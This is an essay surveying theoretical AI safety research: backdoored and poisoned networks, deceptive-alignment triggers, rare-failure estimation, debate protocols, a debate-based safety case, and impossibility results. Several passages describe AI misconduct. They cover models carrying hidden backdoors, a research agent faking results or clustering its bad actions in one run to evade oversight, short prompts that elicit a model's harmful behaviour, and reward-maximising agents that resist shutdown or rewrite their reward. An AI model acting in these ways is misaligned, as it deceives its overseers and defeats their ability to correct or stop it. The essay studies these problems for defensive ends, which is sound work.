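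*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the problem to defenders with unlimited computing power. In their theorem, honest and backdoored training produce weights with almost the same probability distribution, so nobody can reliably tell from the weights which was used. The backdoor's owner can take any input and find a very different one that gives nearly the same output, which might help get something past a filter. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently.

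The theorem applies to networks that take whole numbers as inputs and begin with a fixed random layer that compresses them. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Such pairs of inputs also exist in honestly trained networks of this type, but nobody knows where they are. A defender who inspects the weights therefore finds no visible defect. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that undetectable tampering would make these networks' robustness impossible to certify.

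*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only supply training data has less power. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and can install it only through the labels on a set of training examples. If the resulting model recognises triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule from those labels, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn this way. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately.

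Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not. This result does not apply to the undetectable backdoors because their makers control the weights or the randomness used in training.

Kaneko limits how the backdoor enters the model, not how many inputs it affects. But the result assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part. The defender has none if the backdoor has never been triggered.

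### Triggers that are not random

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their analogy. A deceptive model's trigger would be whatever convinces the model that it is no longer in training, rather than something random. The vote among retrained models may then fail, because the same kind of training that produced the deceptive behaviour could produce it again in all of them.

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses whether the limit on $\varepsilon$ is realistic. If a deceptive model differed from a well-behaved one on much more than $1/d$ of its training inputs, ordinary training would probably encounter and remove the differences. This assumes developers increase the number of training examples in proportion to the number of parameters.

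The argument shows that a high $\varepsilon$ is unlikely, but the theorem needs $\varepsilon$ to be far below $1/d$. If training used ten examples for each unit of VC dimension and found no differences, we could be 95% confident only that $d\varepsilon$ is below about 0.3. The proof's limit of $15d\varepsilon$ would then guarantee nothing. This may be too pessimistic, because neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, which would help the defender as well.

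The limit also applies only to the training distribution. Evidence that a model has been released might appear in one training input in a trillion but in most inputs after release. If that evidence is the trigger, developers cannot use $\varepsilon$ to estimate how often the model will misbehave after release. The defender's guarantee does not apply either, because it covers only triggers drawn from the training distribution.

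Real developers also have an advantage that the game leaves out, since they can observe the whole training process. In the negative result for circuits, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can see how the attacker computed the backdoored function. Other versions would limit the attacker's computing power, or let the attacker choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

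### Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

Another approach is to estimate before release how often a model will fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines this task, called low-probability estimation, for a model $M$, a distribution of inputs $D$ and a test $C$ that returns 1 for outputs of the unwanted kind. The aim is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right].$$

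Clean random tests are little help when failures are very rare, since they can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of a model's structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's internals and the test show that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, compared with about $10^{18}$ for estimating the probability of catastrophe directly.

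A common cause would invalidate the calculation, as it would for redundant copies of a device. If a common cause produced all three conditions together once in a billion inputs, the true probability would be a billion times the estimate, and 3 million samples would probably not include such an input. The Center wants to derive the conditions' independence from an explanation of how the network works.

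Current methods for language models still rely on assumptions of this kind. One method records a model's internal activations on $n$ inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines the parts in all $n^2$ ways, as if they were independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Other methods search for input texts that produce the rare output. For the rarest outputs, they often find none and return an estimate of zero.

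Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion might be the last of nine stages, each with a one in ten chance once the previous stage has occurred. They tested this method on transformers with one, two and four layers, for outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it errs on the high side. The new method relies on a statistical model of the activations, so its estimates can be wrong if the activations don't fit that model.

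*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. The networks have random weights, $n$ units per layer and inputs that follow a bell curve. The algorithm computes the activations' averages, correlations and departures from a bell curve one layer at a time. For networks with a fixed number of layers and certain activation functions, it achieves a typical error of $s$ in time $O(n/s^2)$, while sampling takes $O(n^2/s^2)$. The proof requires $s$ to be at most of order $1/n$.

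The advantage is greater for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as drawing $N$ samples, the algorithm can sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ with an error below 30%. At that rate, the computation needed to draw a million samples would be enough to estimate a probability of one in a hundred million.

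The algorithm does not yet work on trained networks. It tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, and training can make more complicated ones important. A backdoor could be one of them. The Center hopes to supply the missing information through an explanation built up alongside the network during training. It conjectures that every network has a short explanation that allows an estimate at least as accurate as sampling in about the same time. The estimate must also be "mechanistic", which the Center has not formally defined but uses to mean that the estimate does not assume untested inputs behave like tested ones.

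*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes how developers might use such estimates. They would watch training for new structure, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and keep training until the estimate was acceptably low. Watching training matters because a finished network could be obfuscated, like the circuits that no efficient defender can protect. The researcher wants to break a network down into simple pieces that "can't conspire against you". If this worked, the limit on joint failures would come from analysing the network instead of from an assumption. But the Center does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding and using structure in this way.

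The estimate would also be only as accurate as the test $C$ that classifies outputs as catastrophic or safe. The Alignment Research Center warns that a model smarter than the test could find ways to fool it, and the estimate would then count catastrophic outputs as safe.

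## What can be proved when only the judge's errors are bounded?

Some results place no limit on the AI system's goals or how hard it searches, and limit only the mistakes of its judge, which might be a person who rates a chatbot's answers or a test that sorts catastrophic outputs from safe ones. Random mistakes are fairly harmless, but mistakes that recur on the same kind of question are much harder to deal with because a system can learn to exploit them.

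### Random mistakes in preference labels

Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers, each with a label for the answer that a person prefers. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and that every label has the same probability $\eta$ of coming out the wrong way round. The fraction of labels that favour A is then

$$q = (1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\eta}{1-2\eta}.$$

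If developers know $\eta$ and it is below 1/2, they can correct for the label errors. At $\eta = 0.3$, a unanimous preference shows up as 70% of the labels, and the formula restores it to 100%. The correction also magnifies chance variation, so reaching the same accuracy takes roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels, or about 6 times as many at $\eta = 0.3$ and 2,500 times at $\eta = 0.49$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proved a similar result in 2024 for a method that trains a language model directly on such labels.

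We can't determine $\eta$ from the labels alone. If 70% of them favour A, everyone may prefer A but mislabel 30% of the time, or only 70% of people may prefer A and all label correctly. The answer most people prefer is easier to find, because flips at any constant rate below 1/2 don't change which answer has the majority.

Neural networks can benefit from this even when most labels are wrong. In 2017, Rolnick and co-authors trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 random labels for every correct one, and the networks still got more than 90% right. Among those 101 labels, the right digit appears about 11 times and each wrong digit about 10 times, and that small lead is sufficient when there is enough data.

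Alignment researchers disagree about whether it is reassuring that networks can cope with so many wrong labels. Optimists argue that biased human ratings should therefore make an AI system slightly worse, not catastrophic. Critics reply that 90% accuracy is nowhere near enough for a powerful system that people use a vast number of times. It is also unclear which errors to count. A system that reflects on its own goals might notice that a drastic decision doesn't fit its usual ones and look for the mistake. Errors in forming its goals would then matter more than errors in single actions.

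The bigger problem with the optimistic argument is that human errors are not random. Suppose people label 98% of pairs correctly. In the other 2%, a confidently worded wrong answer is paired with a hesitant right one, and 80% of raters choose the wrong one. Only 1.6% of all labels are wrong, far fewer than in the digit experiment. Yet the flip rate on that 2% of pairs is above 1/2, so more data only strengthens the reward model's preference for the wrong answer. Training then pushes the language model towards confident wrong answers, which may soon make up much more than 2% of its output.

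### How a debater finds the one wrong step

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, and each learns to win. If one searches for arguments that would fool the judge, the other has a reason to look for their flaws.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turned this idea into a theorem. It considers tasks that people could check step by step, but only with enormous effort, such as reviewing every passage of a very long contract. In the simplest version, one debater, Alice, writes out all $T$ steps of her reasoning. The other debater, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong. If all her steps are correct, Bob has no wrong step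 to point to.

This protocol needs only a constant number of human judgements, however large $T$ is. An honest debater needs computing time of order $T\log T$, slightly more than the task itself takes, and wins even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits of such a debate a judge has to read. If the task is a logical circuit with $s$ gates, $\log_2 s + 3$ bits are enough. For a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits for Bob's choice of a gate and three more for Alice's values for that gate's two inputs and output. Doubling the circuit's size adds one bit. Unlike the 2023 result, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

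Accuracy is critical when the judge reads so little. The judge's ruling on one step can decide the whole debate, and a debater chooses that step. If a task has a million steps and the judge would get one in 10,000 of them wrong, a dishonest Bob has about 100 correct steps that he can attack successfully. A dishonest Alice could also place her false step where the judge will miss it. A judge who is right about 99.99% of steps might therefore be wrong in nearly every debate.

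The 2023 theorem avoids this problem by treating human judgement as correct by definition. It guarantees the result a complete human review would have reached, including any mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could still work if judges were wrong on a limited set of questions.

### Judges who disagree with one another

The theorem also extends to judges who disagree. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the studies on caffeine and learning, leaving out any with clear flaws. When Alice leaves out a study, she predicts what share of people would call it flawed, say three-quarters. If Bob challenges her, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her prediction.

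This requires that small shifts in opinion don't add up. Otherwise, a million shifts of one in a million each could reverse the conclusion without giving Bob a single step worth challenging. Write $M^O(x)$ for the result of procedure $M$ on question $x$ with judges $O$. The theorem assumes that for some constant $K$ and any other judges $O'$,

$$\sup_x\left|\Pr[M^O(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| < K\,\sup_z\left|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\right|,$$

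where $z$ ranges over the questions put to the judges. The number of ratings then grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the task. It is still large. Even for $K = 1$, the published protocol calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis might reduce this.

The theorem does not treat a shared misconception as an error. If three-quarters of people wrongly see a flaw in a study, Alice's prediction of three-quarters is correct.

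### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out every step is often impractical. In a recursive debate, Alice instead splits her claim into parts, Bob disputes one, Alice splits that part, and so on. If she makes ten parts each time, six rounds are enough to reach any of a million steps. But Bob has to know which part is wrong, and he may be unable to find out.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large number, the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides its possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so one of the ranges must contain a factor. But nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers, so Bob can only guess which range to dispute, which makes Alice's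 argument an obfuscated one. Obfuscated arguments also appeared unprompted in earlier debate experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each part is to be wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that this estimate is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then splits the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
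3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice's bet pays according to what these new probabilities imply about the question.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim as the question and Bob's probability for it as the estimate. In the last round, a human judgement settles the bet.

Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, and a 0% chance that all ten are true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and bet against the 90%. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

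The proof shows that for any strategy of Alice's, Bob has estimates that she can't distinguish from the truth on average, and that he needs only moderately more computing power than she does. The extra power grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round has to have few subclaims.

### What stability requires

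Bob can also use low estimates against an honest Alice. If her conclusion needs every one of 100 subclaims to be true, slight doubts about each could add up to serious doubt about the whole. The theorem therefore needs her argument to be stable. Let $z$ be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and $M_D(z)$ the conclusion that follows from them. The split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon > 0$ and every random list $z'$ in which each single answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$,

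$$\Pr[M_D(z') \ne M_D(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

This has to hold for every split that might come up in Alice's debate. The definition limits how often each answer is wrong but allows any correlation among the errors. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities here, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and corrected the mistake.

The table gives the number of debates needed for a useful training signal with five rounds, and both cost columns omit constant factors.

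| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | Smallest $\rho$ | Debates needed | Factor $2^{3q}$ in Bob's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs all 3 to be true | 3 | 243 | 512 |
| It follows a majority of 3, all true | 1.5 | 8 | 512 |
| It needs all 12 to be true | 12 | 250,000 | 69 billion |
| It follows a majority of 12, of which 8 are true | 4 | 1,000 | 69 billion |

The second row is von Neumann's majority vote under a weaker assumption. If three answers are each wrong 1% of the time and fail independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If their errors may coincide in any way, the majority can be wrong up to 1.5% of the time, which is worse than one answer alone. If an argument's conclusion depends on its subclaims at all, its $\rho$ is at least 1, because all the subclaims that matter might be wrong together with probability $\epsilon$. Stability therefore limits how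 fast the error bound grows from one round to the next, but it cannot make the bound shrink, which is what happens in a quantum computer below the threshold.

With $d$ rounds, the main theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of questions correctly once training has reached a suitable equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing strategy. The theorem assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up and that her splits are stable. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. For a guarantee of 95% accuracy with five rounds, that limit is about two questions in a million when $\rho = 4$ and about nine in 10,000 when $\rho = 1.5$.

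A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument because Bob can still beat her. An honest Alice who knows only an unstable argument also loses, so the protocol would reject some true claims, such as theorems with long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest.

### When people are wrong in the same way

The last round of prover-estimator debate still relies on a human judgement being correct. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of all these debate papers, considered what to do if it sometimes isn't. He assumed that people answer at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, measured over some distribution $\mu$. Nobody needs to know which questions they get wrong.

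He proposes letting Bob overrule the judges. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, and he may replace the human answers to those questions with any he likes. If people wrongly trust some statistical test, an honest Bob can correct their answers about it, so Alice can no longer win with a false result that relies on the test. A dishonest Bob can instead overturn correct answers. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can therefore win only with an argument that holds up under every set of errors within that limit.

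Bob's set of questions would be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Random samples from $\mu$ would show whether Cliff overrules the judges too often. But it might be very hard for Cliff to work out in advance which judgements to reject.

It is also unclear which questions $\mu$ should cover. People might wrongly answer one in 1,000 of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters may steer nearly every debate towards questions that people get wrong. Developers can observe which questions come up in debates, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

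A reader asked how to measure $\varepsilon$ for questions whose right answers are unknown. One reply suggested getting more careful answers and comparing. Another suggested raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped being useful and then lowering it a little, but this would set the budget by how much error the system can tolerate, not by how often people are wrong. The reader also worried that even a small budget could allow Bob too much. The questions about any one computer program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob could overrule the answer to every one of them within the budget.

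Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar error budget with only one AI system. They object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They start from a known procedure that combines people's answers to many questions. Its result must stay the same if up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers change. The AI system runs this procedure, predicting people's answers. It first commits to the full list of questions and answers using a cryptographic fingerprint that prevents later changes, and proves that the result follows from the list. Human judges then check a random sample.

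If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching a system that falsified more than 1% of the answers, even if the list has a million entries. A system that falsified fewer might go undetected, but it could not have changed the result. The 1% also has to cover the judges' own mistakes. If they are wrong on 0.6% of the questions, only 0.4% remains for falsified answers, and the same confidence takes about 750 checks.

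No such shortcut works for every procedure. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. The intuition is that if the result depends on every answer, someone has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues suggest making a procedure more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps when someone slips, but not when people share a misconception.

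### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent is somewhat more capable than people and might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The safety case rests on four claims.

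| Claim | Main support | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play | Further training brings little improvement, and the models aren't avoiding good strategies | A model that avoids winning moves so that training won't reinforce them |
| Debaters who play this well are wrong in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases | A proof about the protocol, and tests of the judges | Obfuscated or unstable arguments, or judges with a consistent bias |
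| The error rate stays below $\varepsilon$ during use | Debate over every action, with regular retraining | Retraining that comes too late |
| Errors at rate $\varepsilon$ cannot cause a disaster | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Sabotage that takes fewer actions, or coordination between runs |

The counterpart of a noise bound in this argument is an assumption about the judges, made in support of the second claim. The error rate $\varepsilon$ resembles such a bound, but it is a conclusion of the argument. During training, an AI model stands in for the human judges. Buhl and colleagues assume that people's judgements have only limited systematic error compared with reality, and that the model's judgements have only limited systematic error compared with people's. They expect random errors to cancel out during training.

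Trial debates could falsify this assumption. If judges keep siding with the same kind of false claim after a capable opponent has made the best case against it, their systematic error on that kind of question is not small. The assumption about the model would fail if the model consistently differed from the people it represents, perhaps because it was colluding with the system in training. Good results would be less conclusive, because judges who do well on mathematics questions with known answers may still have unknown biases about research plans. Nobody yet knows how small the systematic error has to be.

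Recent work gives some reason for doubt. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses earlier experiments in which simple methods seemed to help people evaluate AI answers. It concludes that part of the success probably came from evaluators who knew things the models did not. That advantage will shrink as models improve. Irving similarly said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the encouraging evidence about current models comes from systems that are still below human level in many ways.

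Alignment research by AI agents is one of the uses the safety case is meant to cover. Three of its four authors also wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* with Aleksandr Bowkis. The paper argues that alignment research is full of tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so the agents' work could contain errors that nobody detects, even if no agent intends sabotage. A version published as a post adds that debate may not help, because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten experiments that use the same faulty measurement may look like ten separate reasons to believe a result.

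The fourth claim covers the remaining errors. Since nobody can tell where the judges fail, Buhl and colleagues assume that each of these errors does as much harm as possible, as if a fully competent adversary had chosen it. They then argue that sabotage would require at least $Z$ bad actions in one run, more than the agent can take at error rate $\varepsilon$.

This step also depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, and sabotage takes five bad actions. If errors are independent, five or more occur in about 0.4% of runs. But an agent could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take five bad actions in the fifth. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, but it would sabotage 20% of runs. To keep the sabotage rate below one in a million however the errors cluster, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about five in a billion.

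Retraining might catch an agent that misbehaved like this, but only if the judges recognised the bad actions, and the remaining errors are the ones they miss. The company would also require a paper to pass every one of several debates before using it, but this again does little against a mistake that the judges make every time. Resetting the datacentre has to work, because if runs could coordinate, bad actions could accumulate from one run to the next.

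Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. The largest gap they identify is in the first claim, since nobody knows how to show that a model isn't avoiding good strategies. They also limit the argument to low-stakes uses, because the fourth claim is false when a few bad actions could cause a disaster before retraining corrects the model.

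## Do impossibility theorems rule out a threshold theorem for alignment?

The main negative results about alignment cover broad classes of systems or errors. They rule out a threshold theorem only if they still hold for the narrower class that such a theorem would assume. Similarly, no code can protect a message from an adversary who may change every bit of it, but that does not make error-correcting codes useless, because they are designed for channels that corrupt only part of a message.

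| Negative result | Systems covered | Guarantee it rules out | Assumption a restricted error model could drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Language models that keep some harmful tendency, however faint | Good behaviour on every prompt | Prompts can have any length and contain any text |
| Undecidability | All possible programs | A checker that judges every program correctly | The checker must accept any program, however long it runs |
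| Cost of agreement | Honest agents with different beliefs | Cheap agreement on everything | Objectives and situations are extremely numerous and unrelated |
| Resistance to shutdown | Agents that maximise a single reward | Acceptance of shutdown in every environment | The reward ignores how the agent treats its off switch |
| Hardness of verification | All decision rules of a certain complexity | A fast check for perfect safety | Even the smallest error rate is unacceptable |

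### Harmful prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before the model reads anything. A prompt changes the weights. After prompt $s$, the odds in favour of the bad part are

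$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)},$$

so text that the bad part is much more likely to write makes the model act like the bad part.

Their theorem needs the two parts to be distinguishable. If the bad part writes the prompt, each new sentence must add more than $\beta$ to the logarithm of the odds on average, however long the prompt already is. The bad part must also behave badly after every prompt. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average score has to be at most some negative number $\gamma$. In that case, some prompt of

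$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha + \log\frac1\epsilon + \log 4\right)$$

sentences pushes the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

The prompt can be short because its length grows only logarithmically as $\alpha$ shrinks. With $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, six sentences are enough if the bad part has a weight of one in a billion, and seven if the weight is one in a trillion. Redundancy adds little protection, since the attacker needs less than one and a half extra sentences if the developer samples 1,000 answers and keeps the best-behaved one.

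Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract a model's real bad part, so they used a copy they had trained to behave badly. Text written by this copy made the original model misbehave after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. They also found signs that alignment training lowers $\alpha$ but raises $\beta$, which would make the remaining bad behaviour easier to trigger.

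The theorem applies to models with fixed weights and prompts of unlimited length. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might serve as a guardrail, but a proof of safety would also need a limit on how much each sentence can shift the odds, because a prompt shorter than the one in the theorem might still elicit bad behavior. If no sentence can add more than $c$ to the logarithm of the bad part's odds, then after $L$ sentences those odds are at most $e^{cL}$ times their original value. With $c = 5$, $L = 10$ and an initial weight of $\alpha = 10^{-30}$, the bad part's weight stays below one in 100 million.

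That would be a positive theorem with an error budget, but nobody knows how to establish $c$ for a trained model. A single secret phrase that the bad part often writes and the good part almost never writes could multiply the odds by a very large factor.

### Undecidability

In 1953, Henry Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no program can always tell which ones have it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a version for AI safety. Suppose a checking program could tell whether any given agent would ever do something catastrophic. For any program, we could build an agent that runs it, does nothing else until it finishes, and then causes a catastrophe. The checker's verdict on that agent would show whether the program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program, so no such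 checker can exist.

A checker that never approves a dangerous program must fail to approve some safe ones, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) indicates. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that some systems are safe even though their safety cannot be proved from a given set of axioms.

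A threshold theorem does not require a method for checking every possible system. Von Neumann proved results about circuits he had designed, rather than determining whether an arbitrary circuit was reliable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make the same point about AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Developers could start with parts they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps, which makes its alignment decidable.

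An ordinary neural network always halts, since it does a fixed amount of computation for each answer. The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) explains that one could therefore, in principle, check every input. But even 1,000 bits of input allow about $10^{301}$ possibilities. An agent that calls a network in a loop might run forever, so the preprint proposes adding a counter that eventually stops it. It acknowledges that a decidable system may still be misaligned or impractical to check.

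*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* points out that Rice's theorem covers only a program's behaviour. Structural properties, such as the number of states, are decidable, but the paper regards this as little help because safety concerns behaviour. Yet structure can guarantee behaviour. A program without loops or recursion always stops, and anyone can check for both by reading its text. Software engineers have used proofs about structure to verify an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, even though Rice's theorem applies to kernels too.

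The weakness in this reply is that developers do not assemble language models from parts with proven behaviour. They train a model and get whatever network the training finds. The obstacle to checking such a network is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability.

Nayebi also considers safety over a limited number of steps, and claims that a fast randomised test can decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. This claim looks too strong as worded. Suppose an agent tries one random setting of the variables in a logical formula and misbehaves only if that setting makes the formula true. The test would then determine whether any setting makes the formula true, and few computer scientists believe a fast method for this exists.

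### The cost of agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as an agreement among $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, about $M$ objectives. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for each objective are within $\epsilon$ of one another. In the hardest cases, they must exchange at least on the order of

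$$M N^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$$

bits, even if they are honest, perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable.

The formula alone does not justify such a strong conclusion. For a million objectives, ten agents and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it gives about 660 million bits, or 83 megabytes, ignoring the constant factor. The total becomes prohibitive only if there are astronomically many objectives, for instance if every possible situation needs its own.

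Nayebi's other bounds are more worrying because they depend on $D$, the number of possible situations. For one natural class of methods, the required communication grows in proportion to $D$, which is often enormous. Agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling may need far more, because if they disagree about a situation with a probability of about $e^{-D}$, they need about $e^D$ samples to discover it. Nayebi also calculates that one procedure could take more steps than there are atoms in the universe, but this is an upper limit for that procedure, so a better one might be much faster.

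These results assume the worst possible objectives, where agreement about one situation gives no information about agreement on another. A restricted model could require similar situations to have similar values, or allow disagreement where little is at stake. Nayebi himself recommends using a small set of objectives and focusing on the situations that matter most for safety.

He also proves that agreement is possible, and one of the proofs includes a noise model. In it, agents with limited computing power add noise to their messages, and the noise must have a suitable distribution, such as a triangular one but not a uniform one. But this model covers communication between agents that are trying to agree, and it puts no limit on how often an AI system misbehaves.

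### A guarantee of corrigibility

Nayebi's candidate for a small set of objectives is corrigibility, which here means that an agent accepts correction and shutdown. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, he first proves that no single reward produces corrigibility in every environment if it gives the agent nothing for shutting down and something for carrying on. An agent that maximises such a reward will resist shutdown, and it will rewrite the reward to a higher value if it can.

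His solution gives the agent five scores in order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for failing to defer. In a one-round game, the agent's best policy is always to propose an action and wait for approval. This avoids the negative result because the total score rewards deference directly and the agent has no way to rewrite it within the game. Separating the scores is not the reason, since they still add up to a single number.

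Nayebi then allows for imperfect training. If the learned total is never off by more than a fixed amount, the probability of failure in one round is at most proportional to that amount. This condition limits the largest error in any situation, although the abstract describes it as a limit on the average squared error. Everitt and colleagues rejected a similar limit on reward errors as unrealistic.

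The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. Its conditions on the weights can hold only if the agent values each step less than a ninth as much as the one before, which makes the agent extremely short-sighted. The bound on the probability of failure also grows at least ninefold with every extra step. After ten steps, it includes a factor of more than 400 million. A threshold theorem would have to keep the failure rate low however long the task was.

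Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, proved that a safety layer could make a highly capable agent corrigible. His proof applies only to environments he calls "non-hostile universes", and he warns that forces in a hostile universe might be strong enough to break the layer.

### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the broadest negative claim. It argues that making AI perfectly safe through machine learning is logically impossible. It gives five mathematical arguments and claims that they still apply when a small rate of error is acceptable. If that were true, it would be a serious problem for any threshold theorem, since every such theorem allows some error.

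One argument is about the difficulty of checking that a decision rule is safe. Suppose a rule acts safely only on inputs that make a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables true. The rule is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can check this for every formula. If the formula is not always true, the rule fails on at least one of the $2^m$ inputs. The proof therefore works for any allowed error rate below $2^{-m}$, but for no higher rate.

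Yao argues that powerful systems need an error rate of at most $10^{-9}$, and that checking this is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers only error rates below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of input bits, and this limit shrinks as systems become more complex. At $10^{-9}$ the proof applies only up to $m = 29$, where a computer could try all 537 million inputs. For larger $m$, about 3 billion tests without a failure would be enough to support such a rate, if the tests resembled real use.

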